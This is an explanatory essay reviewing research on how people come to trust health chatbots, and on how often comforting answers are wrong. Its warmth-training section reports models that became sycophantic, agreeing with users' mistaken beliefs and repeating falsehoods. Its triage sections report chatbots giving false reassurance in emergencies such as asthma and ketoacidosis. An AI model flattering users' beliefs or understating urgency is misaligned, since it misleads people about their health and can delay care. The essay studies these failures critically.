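In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a sociable chatbot that asked about their day and shared its tastes in food. Drew then made a false health claim, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew itself, a web page or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

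All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim by a similar amount, between 2.6 and 3.0 points on a seven-point scale. But people trusted Drew more when it had corrected itself, rating its trustworthiness 5.59 out of 7, compared with 4.79 after Dr. Kerry's correction and 4.76 after the web page's. Some people who learned of the error from another source were suspicious of Drew's friendliness in hindsight. One said that Drew had seemed credible at the time, probably "because he was so pleasant".

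People who had told the chatbot Drew more about themselves changed their minds more when Drew delivered the correction (r = .38). This correlation was close to zero when the correction came from Dr. Kerry or the web page. A bond with a chatbot may make people more receptive to what it tells them. Sen and Lee present this as an advantage because it helped a correction work, but it could also make people more likely to believe a false claim. Their experiment can't show whether it did, because everyone met the same friendly Drew before hearing the false claim.

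Drew corrected itself only because the researchers had planned both the mistake and the correction. A chatbot that gives the woman the wrong interval will usually not detect its mistake.

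## How an authoritative tone affects what users accept

The woman may also trust an answer because it sounds expert. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot's competence affected trust far more than its warmth did. If trust makes her less likely to look up the three-month interval, an authoritative tone could do more harm than a friendly one.

An answer may seem authoritative for at least four reasons, none of which guarantees that it is correct. It may be worded confidently, for example by saying "three months" instead of "probably three months". It may be fluent and seem complete. It may cite sources, or it may carry the name of an expert, such as a nurse or a health department.

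Researchers have tested citations and named experts by changing them while keeping the rest of the answer almost the same. In the studies below on confident wording and fluent prose, other things also changed, so it is harder to tell what caused people's reactions.

### Confident wording

Confident wording is part of the answer itself, unlike the confidence percentages and labels shown alongside chatbot answers in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 short chatbot exchanges about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. Eight of the chatbot's answers were worded confidently and seven tentatively. Ten of the 15 were accurate.

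In one study, a chatbot's tone made little difference to how people saw its answers. But people generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative. If they barely noticed the hedging, the study can't show how a more obvious difference in confidence would affect them.

The study also used too few exchanges to separate the effect of tone from the effects of accuracy and of the disclaimers in some answers. Everyone saw the exchanges in the same order, and no clinician reviewed the researchers' judgments of which answers were accurate.

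People did fairly well at spotting errors. Averaged across the exchanges, 75% agreed that the accurate advice was accurate, and 23% said the same of the inaccurate advice. Some 36% believed the wrong advice about headaches, compared with 11% for heartburn. However, the survey asked about accuracy after every exchange, a prompt that the woman with the lump doesn't get. The question probably made people more critical, as a similar instruction did in Bless and colleagues' experiment.

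### Fluent and complete answers

The best-known study of how people judge wrong medical answers from AI is *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. The researchers took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health platform, and had GPT-3, an older language model, answer them too. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers as highly accurate and 44% as having low accuracy.

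The researchers then chose 30 answers by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers. They recruited 300 people, 100 for each of three experiments, and showed each person ten questions with answers.

In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, as expected by chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

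In the second, people rated the answers without knowing who had written them. They said whether each answer was valid and gave the other ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
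| Would look for more information | 3.65 | 3.88 | 3.94 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

People rated the high-accuracy AI answers as significantly more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers. They rated the low-accuracy AI answers about the same as the doctors'. Their willingness to follow the advice, look for more information or seek medical attention did not differ significantly among the three types of answer.

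The abstract of the published version of *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, on the MIT Media Lab's page for the paper, reports a "high tendency to follow the potentially harmful medical advice". That tendency averaged 3.85 out of 5, which is high but not statistically higher than the average for advice from doctors.

A low-accuracy answer wasn't necessarily harmful, either. An answer could fall into that group if one physician called it accurate and the other three said "maybe". Some of these answers may have been vague or incomplete, so a reader who called them valid may not have missed a dangerous error.

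Even so, people rarely called the AI's answers invalid. They did so for 13% of low-accuracy answers and 5% of high-accuracy ones. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.5 and a response criterion (c) of about 1.4, so they were poor at telling the two apart and reluctant to call an answer invalid. Both estimates are rough because they come from group averages.

Fluency may explain part of this. Readers found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors' answers, some of which were typed in a hurry. One doctor's advice on taping an American football player's fingers contains several misspellings and a sentence that is hard to follow. The AI answers were no longer than the doctors', and there was no significant difference between the groups on a standard readability formula.

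But the AI and the doctors also gave different advice, so people may have preferred one set of answers for its content rather than its style. To test the effect of fluency, a study would need to present the same wrong advice in both polished and clumsy prose.

Confident wording is a less likely explanation. When one patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin, the doctor's answer began with "No". The AI wrote more smoothly but sounded less sure, saying that surgery might help though this was not guaranteed.

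Shekar and colleagues asked participants to imagine being the patient while rating answers to other people's questions, but the participants had no symptom of their own to worry about. The researchers didn't vary or measure anxiety, so the study can't show whether relief made participants less careful. They recorded what participants said they would do next, but gave them no opportunity to check an answer.

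### Citations

Citations could make the woman more trusting and also help her find the error. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities with 303 people, who each asked ChatGPT ten questions on any topic. The researchers randomly assigned people to see answers with no citations, one or five. Some people got citations to web pages relevant to the answer, and others got citations to pages chosen at random from those cited for earlier participants' questions.

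People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with none.

The citations appeared as small numbers after the text, so the wording of the answers did not depend on them. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of citations fairly well, although finding the web pages caused a short delay that people without citations did not have.

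People rarely used the citations to check answers. They pointed the mouse at a citation number, which revealed the web page's address, for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (about 10%). This figure overstates how often they checked, because people could see the address without reading the page.

People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Ding and colleagues interpret checking as a sign of doubt, but checking could also have caused the doubt, if someone hovered over a citation number and saw an irrelevant web address. The researchers did not plant errors in the answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether citations cause people to miss errors.

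A link beside "three months" could therefore harm the woman if she takes it as proof that somebody has checked the interval and never opens it.

### A named expert

Naming an expert also raises trust, though usually by a modest amount. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 US adults the same advice, attributed to either a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. They registered their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Participants rated the advice's credibility from 1 to 5, then rated from 1 to 4 whether the patient should follow it.

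Average credibility was 3.53 for the nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The averages for taking the advice were 3.36, 3.20 and 3.22. Describing an AI as a medical specialist therefore gave it no advantage over ChatGPT. The experiment excluded anyone who couldn't say where the advice came from, so the effects could be smaller in ordinary use, where people may overlook a label.

How credible people found the advice depended about as much on whether it matched common sense as on who gave it. In one scenario, a patient with chest discomfort was told either to go to the emergency room or that she probably had acid reflux and could manage it herself. Both pieces of advice were meant to be accurate for the patient they described, but people found the reflux advice less credible.

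People found the more comforting advice less credible, which suggests that they do not accept every reassuring answer. But most people already believe that chest pain is an emergency, so they had a reason to doubt the advice, whereas the woman with the lump has no such reason. Landrum and colleagues did not show anyone deliberately wrong advice, so their experiment measured acceptance but not the ability to spot errors.

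In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) took answers written by health professionals and by GPT-4 and labelled each as coming from either a professional or an AI, regardless of who had written it. In a survey of 142 people, trust averaged 4.04 out of 5 under the professional label and 3.82 under the AI label. Yet people trusted the text written by GPT-4 slightly more than the text written by professionals, at 3.97 compared with 3.89. A laboratory study with 40 people found the same pattern.

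In both studies, people most trusted answers that GPT-4 wrote but that carried a professional's name. The researchers kept GPT-4's answers similar in length to the professionals' and compared the two, so people probably preferred GPT-4's writing more for its style than for its length or obvious differences in content. In the survey, people described AI answers as simpler and better structured.

The laboratory study also tried to measure scrutiny directly by tracking eye movements and recording physiological responses such as heart rhythm and skin temperature. The main analysis found no reliable effect of the label on how often people's eyes stopped on the answer, although some follow-up comparisons suggested that they stopped more often when the label said AI, which could mean closer reading. The physiological results are even harder to interpret. Under the AI label, the heart measure suggested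 that people were calmer, but their skin temperature was higher, which Sun and colleagues took as a possible sign of stress. Neither measure was significantly related to how much people trusted the information.

None of the answers contained a planted error, so it is unclear whether closer reading would have helped anyone catch errors. One survey participant said an AI label made them view information "more critically".

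Shekar and colleagues' third experiment, in which they told people that the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI assistance, is more informative about errors. The doctor label made high-accuracy AI answers seem more trustworthy but had no significant effect on low-accuracy ones. If that difference is real, labeling answers as a doctor's does not make people accept everything. But as with warmth in Yazan and colleagues' study, finding one effect significant and the other not doesn't prove that the two differ.

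An expert's name is sometimes a good sign of an answer's quality. In *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients' Trust*, average trust was about 77 when a dermatologist supervised the app's assessment and 66 when the AI worked alone. It makes sense to trust the supervised app more if the dermatologist actually looks at the mole.

### An official voice that made people more careful

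*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against the idea that authority makes users check answers less carefully. The participants were 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, who advise families on matters such as vaccination and childbirth. They read mock-ups of chatbot conversations and said whether they would follow the advice, about half of which was wrong.

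Where official guidance gave a clear answer, such as on when to vaccinate a baby against tuberculosis, the workers followed 84.7% of the correct advice and 58.7% of the incorrect advice. They also judged harder cases, in which official guidance conflicted with local circumstances. In one, a mother wanted to give birth at a health facility but her family objected. The correct advice was to keep counselling the family, and the incorrect advice was to stop.

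The advice was presented in one of four ways: in neutral wording, as a statistic about what local health workers do, as a story about a fellow worker, or as an official statement from the health department. The table combines both kinds of case. Its counts are calculated from the published percentages, and d′ and c are approximate.

| Voice | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
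|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 21 of 25 | 18 of 33 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Local statistic | 23 of 29 | 20 of 29 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Fellow worker | 24 of 28 | 34 of 36 | −0.53 | 1.33 |
| Health department | 35 of 39 | 2 of 25 | 2.67 | −0.07 |

When advice came in the health department's voice, the workers rejected nearly all the wrong advice and still followed most of the correct advice. Their sensitivity (d′) improved, meaning they got better at telling the two apart rather than becoming more suspicious of everything. With the fellow worker's story, they followed wrong advice slightly more often than correct advice, so d′ is negative.

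In interviews, workers said that the official style made them slow down. One spotted the mistake in the official-sounding advice by comparing it with the right answer, which she already knew. Wadhwa and colleagues did not time the workers' decisions, so the evidence that they slowed down comes from their own recollections.

A simpler explanation may be that the workers had trained on the health department's guidelines, so a false claim about those guidelines contradicted what they knew. A false story about what a colleague did is much harder to dispute. The woman has had no such training, so an answer that began "According to national guidelines" might make her trust the three-month figure more.

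The result also rests on only 25 wrong answers in the official voice. The researchers did not balance the questions perfectly across the four voices, so the official voice could, by chance, have had some of the errors that were easier to spot. The difference was statistically significant, but the study needs to be repeated with more people and questions.

The workers also disliked the official voice. Choosing between two chatbots at a time, they picked the health department's in 11 of 61 comparisons and the fellow worker's in 53. Other users may respond differently to official language. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India judged a medical chatbot partly by whether it talked like their own doctors, and some saw little value in a consultation that ended without a prescription.

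### When a source has usually been right

People may also stop checking a source because it has usually been right, whatever its tone. Psychologists call this automation complacency. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explains it by how people divide their attention. When people have several things to do, they watch a machine that rarely fails less closely, and so miss its failures. This happens to experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't overcome it.

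Suppose the woman has used the chatbot for a year to plan meals and write letters. Early on, she checked 50 of its answers and found one mistake. Checking took time and almost never changed what she did, so she stopped. She would then not look up the three-month figure even if the answer had been hesitant and clumsy, with no citations.

This differs from an effect of tone, but the two are hard to separate. Users may trust an answer with a nurse's name on it partly because nurses have usually been right. The Indian health workers had never used a chatbot based on a large language model, so they couldn't have grown complacent about one. But they had long relied on coworkers for advice, and Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that they transferred that trust to the chatbot that presented coworkers' stories.

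Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's track record in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In four experiments, people answered 30 questions, mostly on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot. In the main comparison, the chatbot had argued either for the right answer in every earlier conversation or for the wrong answer in every one.

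People trusted the helpful chatbot more than the unhelpful one only when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, they trusted the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without it, the unhelpful chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

One part of the first experiment resembles the woman's situation, because some people encountered a false claim after four conversations in which the chatbot had been right. Their confidence moved an estimated 46 points towards the false answer, compared with 23 points among people whose chatbot had been right only half the time. We would expect this difference if a reliable chatbot made people complacent, but the groups had only 24 and 21 people.

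People relied heavily on the chatbot from the first conversation, so its good record did not build their trust from a low level. Their reliance fell only when they saw it make mistakes. They may have already trusted chatbots from using them before, or they may have been responding to how this one argued. Jones and colleagues did not test this by varying its tone.

The woman gets quick feedback on a recipe but not on the interval, so her trust in the medical answer may come largely from the chatbot's success at other things. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, when the chatbot's answer was wrong, people who thought the question was too hard for it did better than others. Doubting a chatbot's ability to answer one question may help even people who trust it with most others.

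If users don't check answers mainly because they are complacent, a less authoritative tone would make little difference. A more accurate chatbot could even make them less likely to catch the remaining errors, because they would see fewer mistakes and so be less wary.

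## How often comforting answers are wrong

If people check accurate chatbots less, it matters how many errors remain and which answers contain them. The woman with the lump can use the chatbot's overall accuracy to decide how careful to be if comforting answers are wrong no more often than others. But if comforting answers are wrong more often, she is most at risk when one makes her feel little need to check.

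Comforting answers could be wrong more often because training a chatbot to be kinder also makes it less accurate. Some mistakes are also comforting, such as telling someone to wait when she should see a doctor.

### Training a chatbot to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether making a chatbot warmer makes it less accurate. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o make each one warmer without changing its content. They then used the rewritten replies to fine-tune, or further train, five language models: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, and one model each from Mistral and Qwen.

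The new style was comforting as well as friendly. In the rewriting instructions, included in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the researchers asked for "sincere reassurance" and "gentle comfort". In effect, they trained the models to give more affective reassurance while trying to keep the facts the same.

The facts in the models' answers changed when the models answered new questions. The researchers used four sets of questions, including medical exam questions reworded as if the user were asking about a relative.

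| Questions | Rise in wrong answers after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The warm models' error rates were on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models' rates, which ranged from 4% to 35%. The rises of 10 to 30 points in the abstract presumably apply to particular models and conditions. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, an original model was asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina and replied that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version replied that many people believed he had escaped and that declassified documents supported the idea.

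The researchers also added sentences about the user's feelings to the questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. Happiness and anger made no significant difference. They did not test fear, which is what the woman with the lump feels. Frightened users might seem to need comfort as much as sad ones do, though this is a guess.

Warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief. Their error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the original models' when the user favoured a wrong answer in the question, and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. Many worried people write messages that combine a feeling with a hopeful belief, such as "I'm really scared, but I think it's just a swollen gland."

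Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether any extra training would have done the same damage by training three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and unemotional style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, though the smallest did worse on the knowledge test. Warmth therefore seems to be the cause, although the cold and warm replies may have differed in other ways. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

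The study compares two versions of each model, so it doesn't show that any one chatbot's kindest answers are the most likely to be wrong. All five models are now old, and companies may use training methods that avoid the problem. The study didn't test readers, so it can't show whether anyone would have believed the errors.

If users also accept a larger share of a warm chatbot's wrong answers, as Yazan and colleagues found, the two effects would compound. For example, if a chatbot gives 20 wrong answers in every 100, users who accept 40% of them would believe 8. With 8.6 more wrong answers and an acceptance rate of 58%, they would believe nearly 17. This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines results from medical exam questions and a trivia quiz.

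### Why published error rates differ so much

Estimates of how often chatbots get health questions wrong range from a few per cent to about half. Much of the variation comes from what the researchers asked and what they counted as an error.

One of the highest figures comes from *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026), an audit in *BMJ Open* by Tiller and colleagues. In February 2025, they asked five chatbots 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Experts judged 49.6% of the answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). The chatbots answered confidently throughout and refused only two of the 250 questions.

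But the researchers designed the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation, as CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* explains. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the results are a poor estimate of how often chatbots give bad answers to ordinary questions, such as what a lump might be.

A problematic answer may do no harm. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four older chatbots answered patients' requests for medical advice. The chatbots gave problematic answers 21.6% to 43.2% of the time, but unsafe ones only 5% to 13% of the time. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* describes a more recent test on a wrist injury. In that test, 8 of 44 answers contained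 something inaccurate or misleading, but none met the researchers' definition of potentially harmful advice.

Tests like these also leave out the user. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 1,298 people in Britain worked through medical scenarios with one of three chatbots or with any source they liked. Given the full scenarios, the chatbots alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were worse at naming conditions than people who chose their own sources, and no better at choosing what to do.

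Some of the loss occurred because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. People also had trouble picking out the correct suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions people listed in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than choosing from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

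The trial also produced a case of false reassurance. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

All three models in the trial are old. Newer ones would probably do better on the scenarios, but their answers would still depend on what people thought to mention.

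### Emergencies rated too mild

The error that matters most for false reassurance is under-triage, which makes a problem seem less urgent than it is. The editorial *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that suggested heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history. The opposite error, over-triage, is more likely to alarm people than to calm them.

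*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Doctors wrote 60 case descriptions, and the researchers submitted each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately.

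In clear emergencies, 33 of 64 ChatGPT Health responses (52%) were too mild, advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Some gave false cognitive reassurance, explaining why the patient need not rush in a way that a layperson would find hard to fault. In a case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, one response described two of the patient's test results as "reassuring". In a severe asthma attack, another noted an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but discounted it because he was "still speaking in full sentences".

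The 52% figure comes from only four case descriptions, two of asthma and two of ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. It seems to have recognised obvious emergencies but underrated those still developing.

It was also often too cautious. Of 128 responses to problems that people could safely watch at home, 83 recommended more urgent care than necessary, usually a doctor's appointment.

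Users may also pass on false reassurance from other people. In borderline cases, the advice changed in 13.3% of responses when the description included family or friends making light of the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when it didn't. About half of all the changes were towards less urgent care, and most of the changed advice was still medically acceptable. If the woman wrote that her sister thought the lump was nothing, the answer might become less predictable but not necessarily milder.

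In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same 60 descriptions to six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The under-triage rate for the four emergency descriptions depended heavily on how the models had to answer.

| Question and form of answer | Emergencies rated too mild |
|---|---|
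| Original exam-style question, answered with a letter and an explanation | 17% |
| Patient-style message, answered in prose | 50% |
| Same patient-style message, answered with a single letter | 21% |

All the prose answers scored as too mild recommended seeing a doctor promptly, typically that day. Many added a condition, such as going to the emergency department if a test for ketones was high. The two AI models that scored the answers had to assign each one a single level of urgency, and they ignored these conditions. A doctor who reviewed a sample thought same-day care was appropriate for the asthma case, so some of the apparent errors were disagreements about the right answer.

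The 52% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often chatbots dismiss emergencies. But the prose answers are safe only if people read the condition attached to the advice and act on it. Someone who stops reading at "get seen today" may wait for an evening appointment when she should be going to hospital.

### Tests of newer chatbots

The most useful recent figures come from Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. In July 2026 they put 150 patients' questions about breathing and lung problems to three chatbots through their ordinary websites. Respiratory physicians rated the answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

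| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice too mild, all questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Advice too urgent, all questions | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Advice too mild, 50 emergencies | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Major safety error, all questions | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Median empathy rating (out of 5) | 4 | 4 | 3 |

False reassurance despite warning signs was one of the most common major safety errors. A third of the questions described emergencies, a far larger share than chatbots receive in practice, so the error rates across all questions are probably higher than a typical user would encounter. The researchers never answered the chatbots' follow-up questions, and doing so might have prevented some of the errors.

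Of the three chatbots, ChatGPT-5.5 received the highest empathy ratings and made the fewest major safety errors, so users can't assume that the kindest chatbot is the least accurate. This doesn't contradict Ibrahim and colleagues, who compared versions of the same model. ChatGPT-5.5 may be more capable than the other two, and a less empathetic version of it might be even safer.

AI systems do much better when they can gather their own information. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work like a panel of doctors, questioning the patient and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for general doctors who could look things up. On emergency department cases, it scored 80% versus 47% for doctors.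 Specialists, who would normally handle the hardest cases, did not take part. The cases were simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish what would happen to real patients.

Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site Internetua that Microsoft got its best results using OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Yet ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the severity of 8% of Xiao and colleagues' emergencies. The tasks were different, but one likely reason for the gap is that Microsoft's MAI-DxO could ask for a scan or a blood test, while ChatGPT-5.5 had to answer from a single message. The chatbot answering the woman with the lump also has only her message. It cannot feel whether the lump is hard or soft, and she may not know that this matters.

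### When checking is worth the trouble

Nobody can check everything, and leaving an answer unchecked is often sensible. Checking pays if

p × q × L > k

Here p is the chance that the answer contains a serious error, and q is the chance that checking would catch it. L is the loss avoided by catching the error, and k is the effort of checking. L and k must be in the same units, such as minutes lost.

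Suppose checking takes 3 minutes (k) and catches half of all serious errors (q), and each error caught saves 500 minutes (L), about a working day. If the chance of a serious error (p) is 2%, checking saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 500 = 5 minutes, more than the 3 it takes. If p is 1%, checking saves only 2.5 minutes and isn't worth doing. The break-even point is k ÷ (q × L), or 1.2%.

The stakes can change this point a lot. If the woman asks how to treat a mild cold, L is small and she can reasonably accept the answer. With the lump, the wrong interval does no harm if it is benign, but could do great harm if it is cancer. Suppose that 1 lump in 50 is serious, and that the delay harms someone with a serious lump as much as losing 100,000 minutes would. L then averages 2,000 minutes, and checking is worthwhile if the chance that the interval is wrong is above 0.3%.

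How the user checks also affects q. For the woman, q is high if she looks at a health service's page on lumps and much lower if she asks the same chatbot again. In the first round of Xiao and colleagues' test, 18 of ChatGPT-5.5's 150 answers were clinically unacceptable. When the researchers asked all the questions again, the advice changed in a way that mattered for only nine. Even if all nine were among the 18, asking again would have exposed only half of the unacceptable answers, and the user still wouldn't have known which version to believe.

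If a search is likely to set off an evening of worry as well as take time, k might be 10 rather than 3, which would raise the break-even point in the original example from 1.2% to 4%. A highly health-anxious person could therefore have good reason to check less than others do, or to ask a doctor or pharmacist instead of searching online.

The published error rates for emergencies can't be used as p, because most people who ask about a symptom don't have an emergency. Suppose 1,000 people ask about chest discomfort, 30 of them have an emergency, and the chatbot correctly tells 800 of the others that they needn't go to hospital. If it also tells 17% of the 30 not to go, about 5 of the 805 people it reassures have an emergency, so p is 0.6%. If it tells 50% of the 30 not to go, 15 of the 815 people it reassures have one, so p is 1.8%. With a break-even point of 1.2%, checking is worthwhile only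 in the second case. Whether people should check could therefore depend on how the chatbots' answers are scored, which is disputed, although a missed emergency is usually much worse than losing 500 minutes.

### Why users misjudge the chance of an error

A user who knows exactly how often a chatbot is wrong can still check the wrong answers. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, of which 10 contain a serious error. Six of the errors are among 300 comforting answers and four are among the other 700. The overall value of p is 1%, but it is 2% for comforting answers and about 0.6% for the rest. With the same q, L and k as in the original example, the results in minutes are:

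| Answers the user checks | Loss avoided | Cost of checking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 2,500 | 3,000 | −500 |
| The 300 comforting ones | 1,500 | 900 | 600 |
| The other 700 | 1,000 | 2,100 | −1,100 |

A user who relied on the overall rate of 1% would check nothing and miss a gain of 600 minutes. A user with the natural habit of checking only the answers that worried her would do worst.

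No study appears to have compared error rates between the same chatbot's more and less comforting health answers, so the 2% and 0.6% are invented. Ibrahim and colleagues' results make a difference like this plausible. The triage tests support it less, because they found many errors that would have alarmed people rather than reassured them.

Comforting answers may deserve more checking even if they are wrong no more often than other answers. A wrong answer that sends the woman to a doctor unnecessarily takes up an afternoon and causes her some worry, but one that tells her to wait could delay treatment for cancer. If p is 1% for every answer but L is 1,000 for the comforting ones, checking a comforting answer saves 5 minutes on average and again takes 3.

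A chatbot's confidence is little help in estimating how likely a comforting answer is to be wrong. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) required the chatbots to report their confidence in each recommendation. It was high in 95.6% of cases, including all 23 in which they rated a psychiatric emergency too mild.

Experience can also mislead users, because they tend to discover alarming mistakes sooner than comforting ones. If a chatbot wrongly tells the woman that her lump is probably cancer, a doctor may correct it within days. But if it tells 100 women to wait too long and 98 of them have harmless lumps, most of the 98 will remember it as having been right and will trust it more the next time it tells them to wait.

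## Which changes to answers have been tested

Users are unlikely to learn from experience which comforting answers to doubt, so they may need a reminder in the answer itself. Chatbot companies already display a line such as "AI can make mistakes" below the conversation. Researchers have tried more detailed warnings, marking uncertain passages and removing doubtful text.

Changes to a chatbot's answers can affect how much people trust it, how often they check it, and how well they tell its wrong answers from its right ones. Only better detection of errors directly protects the woman with the lump, and less trust or more checking doesn't guarantee it. She could trust chatbots less and still not know that three months is too long. She could also confirm that most armpit lumps are cysts or swollen glands but not check the three-month interval.

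In the experiments below, people judged answers to questions the researchers had chosen. Nobody had a symptom of their own to feel reassured about.

### Warnings

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard warning with a much more detailed one. Of 500 US adults, 116 saw only the standard line at the bottom of a simulated chat. The other 384 first worked through a set of cards that each named a risk, showed a health conversation where it arose, and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. Some sets covered risks specific to health, and some also explained why language models make such mistakes. Everyone then read the same five conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness.

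Trust in chatbots for health information averaged 2.73 out of 5 among people who had seen the cards and 3.13 among those who had seen only the standard line, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones did. Explaining the causes of the mistakes made no clear difference.

The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This isn't necessarily a failure, since people who learn that a chatbot can be wrong in ways they can't spot have good reason to feel less sure of themselves. But they also need to know what to do about it. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which frightening messages worked better when they also told people how to respond.

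The cards made people less likely to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, but people still preferred the chatbot for emotional companionship. One conversation can serve both purposes. The woman might open the chat because she is frightened and alone, and leave with a date for seeing a doctor.

Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether participants checked answers or noticed errors. All participants saw some form of warning, so the experiment can't show whether the standard warning has any effect.

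*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) reports an experiment that compared answers with and without a generic warning. Each of 419 people read 18 answers to general questions. Six were right, six contained a subtle fabrication and six an obvious one. For about half the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

The warning raised detection of subtle errors from 25% to 32%, and of obvious errors from 48% to 57%. People rated the right answers as equally accurate with and without it, at about 4 out of 5. So the warning seems to have helped people tell wrong answers from right ones, rather than just making them doubt every answer. A direct test also found that its effect varied with the type of answer.

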